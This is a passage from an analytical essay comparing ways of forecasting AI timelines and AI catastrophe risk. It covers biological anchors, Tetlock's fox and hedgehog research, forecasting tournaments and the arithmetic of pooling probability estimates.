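F is the computation the network does for each second of experience, which Cotra put at about 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. P is the number of adjustable values in the network, about 3 × 10¹⁴. K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with the size of the network. H is the *horizon length*, roughly how much experience the network needs before its performance can be judged. A next-word prediction can be judged at once, but judging how well a network manages a research project might take months. If H is 1,000 times longer, training takes 1,000 times as much computation. Cotra's median estimates ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, depending mostly on H.

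She then gave each anchor a probability of being right:

| Anchor | What training requires | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times what a brain does while a person grows up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 30% |
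| Long horizon | Feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgement, and she gave reasons for them. If a cheap training run were enough, some company would probably have done it already, so she ruled out amounts of computation that developers had already used and reduced the probability of amounts they could easily afford. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. At the other extreme, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft, had used less computation in training than evolution used in one second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Cotra therefore doubted that training would need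 more computation than the evolution anchor, though she said a 25% chance of this would also be defensible.

She combined the anchors by taking a weighted average of their probabilities, the method Beckstead had recommended to Karnofsky in 2014. As an invented example, suppose the largest training run anyone can afford in some year has a 95% chance of being large enough if the lifetime anchor is right, 70% for the short horizon, 50% for the genome, 40% for the medium horizon, 5% for the long horizon and no chance otherwise. With her weights, the overall chance is 36.5%.

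The six anchors are better described as six versions of one model than as six perspectives. They all rest on the assumption that enough computation will produce transformative AI, and they use the same forecasts of how fast chips will improve and how much companies will spend.

### Weighing the reports together

Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, made a more independent check in 2021. He ignored the details of AI and asked how likely success was, given how long people had been trying. Suppose the chance of success in the field's first year, 1956, was 1 in 300. After n years of failure, a standard rule puts the chance for the next year at 1 in (300 + n), which gives about a 4% chance of success between 2020 and 2036. Davidson's central estimate, which also allowed for the rapid growth in researchers and computing power, was 8%. In another report that year, he concluded that economic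 history and theory gave no good reason to dismiss the possibility that AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year this century.

In September 2021 Karnofsky set the main estimates side by side and gave his own:

| Source | By 2036 | By about 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Biological anchors | Over 10% | 50% (by 2055) | 80% |
| Davidson, from past effort | 8% | 13% | 20% |
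| Karnofsky's conclusion | Over 10% | 50% | About 67% |

Karnofsky did not publish his weights, but we can estimate them. A plain average of the three figures for 2100 is 57%. To get 67% while weighting the survey and the anchors equally, he would have had to give Davidson's figure a weight of about 15%. That seems reasonable, since Davidson had deliberately left out most of what people knew about AI. Karnofsky also argued that no established field studied the question, so there was no expert consensus to support or contradict his conclusion.

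These reports were about when AI would arrive. Open Philanthropy handled the size of the risk separately, mainly through Carlsmith's six premises.

### Yudkowsky's attack

In December 2021 Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's report, arguing that an AI would not become intelligent the way brains or species do, so the computation they used is almost no guide to how much an AI needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and expected computers to match the brain by about 2010. Yudkowsky thought that combining several such numbers could not help if none of them was related to the answer. He also expected new methods to change how much computation AI needs, and thought AI would probably arrive before 2050.

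Karnofsky replied later that month that he valued the report mainly for setting rough bounds on when transformative AI might arrive, not for predicting a year. Most of Yudkowsky's objections were reasons to expect it sooner than the report did. They therefore did little to weaken the claim Karnofsky cared about, that transformative AI had a good chance of arriving this century and a real chance within 15 years.

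This is a good defence of how Karnofsky used the report, because an upper limit needs only one sufficient route to AI and can hold even if most of the anchors are irrelevant. But the report also produced a median of around 2050, which most people remembered. Yudkowsky's criticism applies much more strongly to the median, which depends on all the weights.

The dispute resumed in 2026, when Alexander looked back at the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He defended the combination by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon one barely changes the forecast. With the invented figures above, the medium-horizon anchor alone likewise gives 40% instead of 36.5%. A critic on LessWrong responded by imagining an economist whose forecast of normal growth includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance that aliens share their technology.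 Even if these extremes cancel out, they would make a finance minister question the rest of the forecast. The comparison is unfair to Cotra, who had reasons for including her extremes, but errors that cancel out are not evidence that a method works.

Alexander reports that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and that most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He also credits the report with foreseeing the present boom and the importance of scale. By 2022, Cotra had already moved her median to about 2040.

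One likely reason for the error is that she expected better methods to halve the computation required only about every three years for the less demanding anchors. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation required for language models had halved about every eight months. Over six years, the slower rate reduces the computation needed for training by a factor of 4 and the faster rate by a factor of about 500. Using six anchors gave little protection against this mistake, because faster progress in methods reduces the computation needed to reach every one of them.

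### Partial policy wins

People still use Karnofsky's distinction to explain disagreements about what to do. In 2025, a forum user called tlevin wrote that people at an effective altruism conference often argued that a particular policy or technical success would not matter unless a harder one followed. tlevin thought the harder one might well never come, but could imagine ways the easier one might matter a great deal anyway. tlevin attributed the disagreement to the difference between cluster and sequence thinking.

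Suppose the easier success is a law that makes AI companies report dangerous incidents, and the harder one is an international limit on training, which has a 20% chance of happening. If the law reduces the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points with the limit and by nothing without it, the average reduction is 1 point. If the law also reduces the risk by 1 point without the limit, because a regulator might act on a report in time, the average is 1.8 points. Someone who assumes the law is useless without the limit misses nearly half of its benefit.

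Another commenter objected that a sequence thinker can do this calculation too, simply by adding the other route to her model. tlevin's side replied that sequence thinking can include such routes, but that people who use it tend to build models that are too simple and wrongly conclude that some step is necessary. The objector answered that this departed from Karnofsky's definition, which concerns whether you use one model or weigh the conclusions of several. The objector also doubted that anyone had evidence that sequence thinkers make this mistake more often.

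The objector was right about the definition. tlevin had already thought of how the easier success could matter, and a single model can include any route that someone can describe. Cluster thinking would add something only for routes that nobody has thought of. For example, a cluster thinker might support the reporting law because similar laws in aviation or medicine had helped in ways their drafters did not expect, even if he could not say how this one would help.

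## Which style of reasoning has forecast better?

Most of the evidence on whether reasoning style affects forecasting accuracy comes from politics. For almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from people whose work involved forecasting, such as economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts.

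Collins describes the method in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. For example, an economy might grow by less than 1.75%, by more than 3.25%, or by something in between. Tetlock then scored the experts on *calibration* and *discrimination*. Forecasters have good calibration if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They have good discrimination if they give high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because her forecasts are the same for wet days and dry ones.

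### Foxes and hedgehogs

Style of thinking made a significant difference to the experts' accuracy, while education, years of experience, political ideology and access to classified information did not. Tetlock asked the experts how they think and placed them on a scale between "hedgehogs", who know one big thing, and "foxes", who know many things. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes hedgehogs as applying one analytical tool to many subjects, keeping their analysis simple, and often calling things certain or impossible. It describes foxes as using many tools and sources and being less sure of themselves. Hedgehogs said "moreover" more often than "however", while foxes kept saying "but" and "although".

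Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives their scores on a measure where higher is better:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Extending the recent trend in each case | 0.025 to 0.035 |
| Statistical models | 0.070 |

Foxes beat hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. But foxes did only a little better than chance, and most did worse than a simple rule that predicts more of the same. The best human forecasters explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 47% for the statistical models.

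Foxes loosely resemble people who rely on many weak arguments, and hedgehogs loosely resemble people who rely on one strong argument. But Tetlock's scale also reflected *need for closure*, a wish to settle questions quickly and an impatience with ambiguity. Someone can follow a single argument patiently, with a tentative probability for each step, as Carlsmith did. We can't tell from Tetlock's results whether hedgehogs did badly because they used one theory or because they were too sure of it. The statistical models are also evidence against simply concluding that variety forecasts better, since each applied one explicit method without exceptions. This was possible because economies and governments leave long records to fit a model to, but no such records exist for AI takeoff.

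In a 2007 Econlib post, Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. Tetlock left out questions with obvious answers, which experts would have got right, and gave random guessers no chance to make absurd predictions, such as an economy growing by a million per cent. This is a good reason not to conclude that experts know almost nothing, but it doesn't explain why foxes did better than hedgehogs, because both groups answered the same kinds of question.

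### Long-range forecasts in one's own field

Foxes predicted better inside their own field than outside it, but hedgehogs predicted worse inside theirs. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said that experts with strong opinions and a taste for simplicity were most likely to fail badly on longer-term forecasts, and that more knowledge made this worse. They used what they knew selectively to justify increasingly extreme predictions. Experts with a high need for closure were also especially likely to exaggerate how well they had done on such forecasts.

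This looks bad for Ruth, who uses one theory to make a dramatic forecast about a subject she knows well. But hedgehogs lost points mainly because they predicted too much change, as LeCompte explains in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*. That habit lowers accuracy scores much more when most things stay roughly as they are than when they don't.

Tetlock also said that hedgehogs would be over-represented among the people who made the most far-sighted predictions of the previous 50 years. His example was Winston Churchill, who warned as early as 1933 that Britain could not coexist with Nazi Germany, while more flexible politicians thought it could. Churchill also opposed self-government for India and once compared Gandhi to Hitler, because he saw both as threats to the British Empire. The same way of thinking produced both judgements, and in 1933 it would have been hard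 to tell which to trust.

Foxes also learned more from their mistakes. After an outcome that surprised them, they changed their minds by about 59% as much as they should have under the rules of probability, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. When Sinick relied on single arguments, by contrast, his opinions kept changing too much. Perhaps people with one argument tend to change their minds too much while they are still building it, and hardly at all once they are committed to it.

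### Imagining too many scenarios

The foxes' advantage disappeared in one of Tetlock's experiments. Consultants often ask clients to imagine a wide range of futures to make them less overconfident. Tetlock tried this with experts on Canada, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's separation. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. He then divided the outcomes into detailed scenarios that combined different election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. The average expert's probabilities now added up to 158%, and the foxes' to 209%.

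In an earlier Econlib post (2006), Caplan notes that the exercise made people raise their probabilities for events that never happened, and that foxes who specialised in the topic made the largest errors. Hedgehogs mostly dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their theories, so the exercise did them little harm. Even after people were asked to adjust their figures to add up to 100%, the foxes' forecasts were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs'.

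Tversky and Koehler's students made a similar mistake when they estimated causes of death separately. In Tetlock's exercise, however, the habit that usually helped foxes made the mistake worse. People who take every consideration seriously need a way to avoid giving a vivid one more weight than the evidence supports. This applies equally to lists of ways AI could cause a disaster and lists of ways people could prevent one. It applies less to Sinick's method of collecting evidence about a single claim, because new evidence can lower the claim's probability, whereas people tend to give each new scenario some probability of its own.

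### Why combined forecasts do well

The difference in accuracy between foxes and hedgehogs almost vanished when Tetlock averaged the forecasts within each group. The foxes' average was more accurate than about 70% of individual foxes, while the hedgehogs' average was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. Hedgehogs made more extreme mistakes, but they had different theories, so many of their mistakes cancelled out.

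A common measure of error, the *Brier score*, shows why averaging works. It is the square of the difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For any group of forecasters:

error of the average forecast = average error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose one person gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it a 50% chance, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average of their forecasts is 70%, which has a squared error of 0.09. The average forecast never has a larger squared error than the forecasters do on average, though the best forecaster may do better.

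Averaging helps much less if everyone is wrong in the same direction. If the two forecasts had been 2% and 10%, the average error would have been 0.885 and the error of the average forecast 0.884. Hedgehogs therefore benefit from averaging only if they disagree with one another. Ten people gain almost nothing by pooling their estimates if they all expect a fast takeoff because of the same argument, or all doubt it because of the same growth record.

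A later tournament showed how much pooling can add. Between 2011 and 2013, an American intelligence research agency had five teams compete on more than 200 questions about world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best methods of combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by 60%. Better recruits, training, and teams or prediction markets each added roughly 10%, while better statistical methods of combining forecasts added another 35% over a plain average. The project also put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams, and these "superforecasters" kept their lead the following year.

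Part of the statistical improvement came from *extremising*, which means moving the average further away from 50%. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each has an independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each says 67%, and so does their average, but someone with both pieces of evidence should say 80%. Extremising partly corrects for this. If both people had instead got their evidence from the same newspaper article, 67% would have been right. Tetlock's team could use earlier questions with known answers to estimate how far to move the average, as he explained in a class for Edge (2015), but no such questions exist for AI takeoff.

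### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked in teams from June to October, wrote down their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. Hadshar, who wrote about the AI results with the institute, gives the median answers for 2100:

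| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Nobody can score these forecasts yet, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. People who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. This might mean that better forecasters worry less, although predicting other people's answers is a different skill from predicting what AI will do. Superforecasters did better than experts on this measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known.

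By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends.

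On AI, both groups expected too little. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

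The experts' probability for the Olympiad result was 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives 65 to 1 in favour of trusting the experts about AI progress. But the outcomes are far from independent, since language models' faster-than-expected improvement would make all four more likely. Counting them as a single piece of evidence gives a ratio between 2 and 4.

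The experts may also have done better on AI partly because they expected more progress in general. On climate technology, both groups expected too much, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Different experts answered the climate and AI questions, but enthusiasm for one's own field would explain why experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

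The institute found no significant relation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk, and the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried about AI. This is weak evidence in either direction, because the questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and carbon capture, and skill at forecasting those may have little to do with skill at judging AI.

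Greater accuracy about AI progress would not settle the dispute about extinction either. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. This assumption therefore narrowed the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises also mainly doubted the later steps. In the tournament, sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves, and a mathematics medal provides little evidence about any of these points.

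### Forecasts of AI since the tournament

The superforecasters' errors on AI were part of a pattern. Between 2021 and 2023, Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to forecast AI's scores on tests such as MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. Steinhardt, who knew machine learning well, and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did best. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

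A more recent survey had better results. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest began asking people to predict the following year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI analysed their answers:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
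| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Most of these people thought roughly as Ruth does. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Their benchmark forecasts were good on the whole but covered only the next year, while the tournament's participants forecast up to three years ahead and finished before ChatGPT appeared. Within the survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

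Ajeya Cotra came third, although her biological anchors report had put the median date for transformative AI around 2050. Evidently, someone can predict the next year well without having a good model of the next thirty.

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored a wider range of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were also too low. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

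The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but by September it had scored 94%.

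The scenario *AI 2027* did unusually well. It is a single detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and progress then surges, so it is about as close to sequence thinking as a published forecast gets. By Todd's account, events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the story. The largest AI company's revenue was about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion in the scenario. This is evidence that a detailed causal account can forecast well. But it is only one account, it attracted attention partly because it was bold, and the surge, its most dramatic part, is still mostly in the future.

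Company leaders' success has a similar limit. They can see models that the public can't, which probably helps, but they also have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress whether or not it is coming. Over 18 months of very fast progress, both the access and the incentive would have moved their forecasts in the right direction. If AI had stalled in 2025, their forecasts would have been the least accurate.

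### Which trend to extend

Extending a trend is an outside view, and it has one of the best records here. It beat most of Tetlock's experts, and nobody in the persuasion tournament clearly improved on it. In the 2025 survey, some of the low forecasts for Cybench came from people who thought the test sounded hard and did not extend the existing scores. But the institute adds that extending trends did well in the tournament partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

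But forecasters still have to choose which trend to extend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged the scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a test score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly. For revenue, people in the AI Digest survey extended growth of two or three times a year, but actual growth was nearly five times.

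Tom could extend the trend in AI models' scores and expect rapid progress, or extend the trend in world economic growth and expect very little change. Both are outside views, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this kind of choice in 2008. The forecasts scored so far favour the first approach for predicting AI's abilities, but not yet for predicting the economy. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by late 2026.

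### Accuracy, style and takeoff

The superforecasters' poor results on AI don't necessarily count against cluster thinking, because superforecasters are identified by their accurate records, whatever method they used. Tetlock told his class that good forecasters have high fluid intelligence, make fine distinctions between probabilities, and are open-minded in a nearly foxlike way. Only the last of these concerns the choice between one argument and many, and some top forecasters regularly multiply the probabilities of separate steps. The experts who beat the superforecasters on AI may not have relied on one argument either, and may just have known more about AI. In Steinhardt's contests, the Metaculus crowd, which combines many people's views, was among the most accurate forecasters, so his results don't suggest that combining views is the problem. Whether weighing many considerations makes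 estimates of AI risk too low is a separate question.

All of the scored AI forecasts also cover short periods. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found few lessons in past forecasts of ten years or more, because the forecasts were often too vague to check. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined precise forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

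Finally, AI can progress rapidly without a fast takeoff. Ruth's argument requires AI to speed up its own improvement so much that society cannot adjust, but more computing power and better training by human researchers could have been enough for AI to win a gold medal in mathematics. Tom could have predicted every benchmark score correctly and still doubted that the returns on research would stay high. Someone convinced of a fast takeoff since 2008 could have gotten every score wrong because they expected the first capable AI to come from a small team with a clever idea.

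## Does weighing many considerations bias estimates of AI risk toward optimism?

Superforecasters have mostly given low estimates of AI risk, and they also expected too little progress in AI. Expecting AI to advance slowly and expecting advanced AI to be safe are different kinds of optimism, and people can be wrong about one and right about the other. So the two may not both come from a habit of letting many ordinary considerations outweigh one alarming argument.

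Suppose Tom gives a 20% chance to AI outperforming people at nearly all work by 2050, and a 1% chance that such AI would then cause a catastrophe. He therefore puts the overall risk at 0.2%. If recent progress persuades him to raise the first figure to 90%, the overall risk rises to 0.9%. He has fully corrected his mistake about speed, and he still thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. Faster progress might also leave less time to make AI safe, which would be a reason to raise the second figure, but he can't tell from benchmark scores how much to raise it.

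Many sceptics hold this combination of views. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute studied a group of people who doubted that AI was very dangerous. Their median estimate was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by then at 0.12%.

### Expecting a normal future

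Regression to normality means demanding more robust support for a conclusion the stranger its implications are, as Karnofsky does. This lowers estimates of the chance of human extinction. It should also lower estimates of the chance of extremely good outcomes, such as AI ending disease and poverty within a decade. Suppose Ruth's argument gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, a 30% chance of an extremely good future and a 50% chance of a fairly normal one. Tom gives half his weight to her argument and half to the view that the future will be normal, which gives each extreme a 1% chance. He ends up with a 10.5% chance of catastrophe and a 15.5% chance of an extremely good future.

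Tom has cut both figures by about half, so he has not become more hopeful overall. He would be biased toward optimism if he applied the rule to Ruth's fears but not to AI companies' promises. But his estimate of the risk has still fallen a long way, which is a mistake if powerful AI makes a normal future unlikely.

People also disagree about what is normal. The sceptics in the institute's study started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Those worried about AI started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. Both are patterns from the past, and someone who moves their estimate towards the second will become more worried.

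Karnofsky's essay on GiveWell's blog applies the rule to the actions an argument is used to support, which changes the rule's effect again. The rule allows testing a dangerous product before selling it, since that is ordinary behaviour, but counts against building machines more capable than all of humanity. Karnofsky also thought that the worse the means, the more robust the case for the ends should be. By that standard, a company that accepts a 5% chance of killing everyone needs a very robust argument that the benefits are worth it.

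### Limiting the influence of high stakes

Robert Wiblin objected to cluster thinking because of sandboxing, which caps the influence of an uncertain argument however high the stakes. He imagined that we believe nothing exists beyond the solar system. One charity works to make space colonisation more likely, and another helps people without affecting colonisation. Because the solar system is so large, the first charity scores 5 out of 5 for possible impact, but it still loses to the second once we weigh everything else.

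Scientists then discover 100 billion galaxies, each with 100 billion stars, so the universe is about 10²² times larger than we thought. The first charity already has the top score for impact, so it still loses by about the same margin, even though leaving Earth now seems enormously more important.

Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking improves the typical outcome and the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions, because a single mistake is less likely to ruin the result. But he expected its failures to be concentrated in the cases that matter most, so the average outcome might be worse. Suppose 99 decisions are worth 1 point each and one is worth 1,000. Someone who gets only the important one wrong scores 99, while someone who gets it right but gets 29 of the others wrong scores 1,070. He also granted that sequence thinking can make people fanatical, and said that nobody he knew favoured using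 only one style.

In reply, Karnofsky did not accept that ignoring the discovery was necessarily wrong. He thought an ideal reasoner trying to maximise expected value could easily ignore it too. He also denied that cluster thinking sacrifices the average outcome for the typical one. His examples, such as the drunk person with an argument for jumping, were meant to show that sequence thinking can recommend clearly irrational actions, not merely ones that usually fail. To address the neglect of scale, he suggested that some people explore seemingly important causes and strengthen the case for them.

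The disagreement depends partly on how often arguments that claim enormous stakes are right. If one in ten is right, a decision that appears to be worth 1,000 points is worth 100 on average, and ignoring it loses a lot of value. If one in 10,000 is right, the decision is worth a tenth of a point. But Karnofsky's reply doesn't fully deal with the discovery of the galaxies. If that discovery multiplied both the speculative estimate and its uncertainty by 10²², his averaging formula would give the space charity a slightly lower combined value. This seems wrong when the increase comes from a well-established fact about the universe.

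Carl Shulman, another commenter, suspected that enormous differences between causes often arise because people assess them inconsistently, for example by counting future generations for one cause but forgetting them for another. He expected the differences to be much smaller if people made the most ambitious plausible case for every cause.

The cap matters less for AI risk than for the space charity. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to about 80 million deaths on average, so someone can ignore future generations and still think the problem is very important. Karnofsky made AI risk a priority without relying on a tiny probability of an astronomical loss. Sandboxing also limits actions, not probabilities, so it biases an estimate of risk only if people go from "I won't act on this argument" to "this argument's conclusion is unlikely".

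### Combining ten estimates

Anyone who consults several perspectives on how likely a catastrophe is has to combine their answers, and the rule for doing this can change the result a great deal. Suppose nine perspectives put the risk at 1% and one puts it at 60%. The arithmetic mean is:

(9 × 1% + 60%) ÷ 10 = 6.9%

The *geometric mean of odds* multiplies the ten odds and takes the tenth root. A probability of 1% is odds of 1/99, and 60% is odds of 1.5, so:

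((1/99)⁹ × 1.5)^(1/10) ≈ 0.0167

Odds of 0.0167 are a probability of about 1.6%. The *median* is the middle of the ten figures when they are in order, which is 1%. The table shows what happens if the figures change:

| Rule | Nine at 1%, one at 60% | Nine at 1%, one at 99% | Nine at 60%, one at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6.9% | 10.8% | 54.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.5% | 47.6% |
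| Median | 1% | 1% | 60% |

The median ignores a lone dissenter in either direction, so it gives the lowest answer when the dissenter is worried and the highest when the dissenter is calm. It works well if the dissenter's figure may be a typo or a joke, but badly if the dissenter knows something the others don't.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when some of these rules are correct. The arithmetic mean is right when each figure describes a different case and only one case applies. For example, a claim about "Cambridge" might have a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts. If the speaker is equally likely to mean either, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. Similarly, 6.9% is right if exactly one of the ten perspectives describes the world correctly and all ten are equally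 likely to be the correct one.

The geometric mean of odds is correct for two sources with independent evidence if both exaggerate by squaring the odds their evidence justifies. Suppose we start from even odds, and each source has evidence that justifies 4 to 1 but reports 16 to 1. Together, the evidence justifies 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is also the geometric mean of the two reports.

If the sources have independent evidence and report it accurately, neither average is right. Tammet and colleagues explain that one should instead multiply the odds and correct for the starting probability that all the reports share. Suppose all ten perspectives start from 1%, and nine of them stay there because they have no evidence either way. The tenth has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 148.5, which raises 1% to 60%, so the correct combined answer is 60%. But if all ten started from even odds and nine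 each had separate evidence that lowered them to 1%, the correct answer would be far below one in a trillion.

Whether 6.9% is too high or too low therefore depends on what the nine low figures are based on. If Tom enters the growth record or the careers of past inventors as a perspective that puts the risk at 1%, it will lower the average even though it may be no evidence of safety. This is probably the most important way that weighing many considerations can make someone too optimistic.

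Professional forecasters often prefer to combine estimates with the geometric mean of odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that it gives proper weight to experts' low probabilities, which the arithmetic mean does not. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider gives it 0.1%. If the insider says 0.01% instead, the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, but the geometric mean falls from 1.0% to 0.3%. That drop is sensible if the insider has seen, say, an unpublished timetable, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what superhuman AI would do.

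The geometric mean also did slightly better than the median and the arithmetic mean on 847 resolved Metaculus questions, with an average Brier score of 0.116 against 0.121 and 0.122 respectively (lower is better). But these questions each had many forecasters who gave a considered answer to the whole question.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) says the choice should depend on the context, especially how one scores forecasts. If an event happens, the Brier score penalizes a forecast of 0.01% barely more than a forecast of 1%. A logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, penalizes the 0.01% forecast twice as much as the 1% forecast. The difference between a 0.01% and a 1% chance of extinction clearly matters, but people who care about it still need to know which of the two is right.

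The case for the arithmetic mean is simplest when someone doesn't know whom to trust. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give a claim a 1% and a 10% chance. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If one expert is right and each is equally likely to be, the probability that the claim is true is 5.5%, and anyone who bets as if it were 3.2% should expect to lose money.

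### Froolow's estimate of 1.6%

In 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist who writes online as Froolow, used a geometric mean to argue that most people concerned about AI had overestimated the risk. He asked 42 readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten for the probabilities of steps based on Carlsmith's premises. He picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers. He repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 results was 1.6%, which he gave as the best estimate of the risk that AI would escape human control and cause a catastrophe, assuming that people build such AI.

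Bates had borrowed the method from work on why we see no aliens. Suppose a coin toss decided whether there were ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average number would be five billion, but it would not be surprising to see none. Bates argued that an average risk can likewise hide the fact that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. About half of his 5,000 results were below 3%.

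The comparison fails when the quantity is itself a probability. If a coin toss decides whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, we face an 18% risk until we learn how the coin landed. A commenter also noticed that 7.6% of Bates's results were above 35%. If these results describe the worlds we might be living in, as Bates said, the high-risk worlds alone make the overall chance of catastrophe at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, so it can't be 1.6%.

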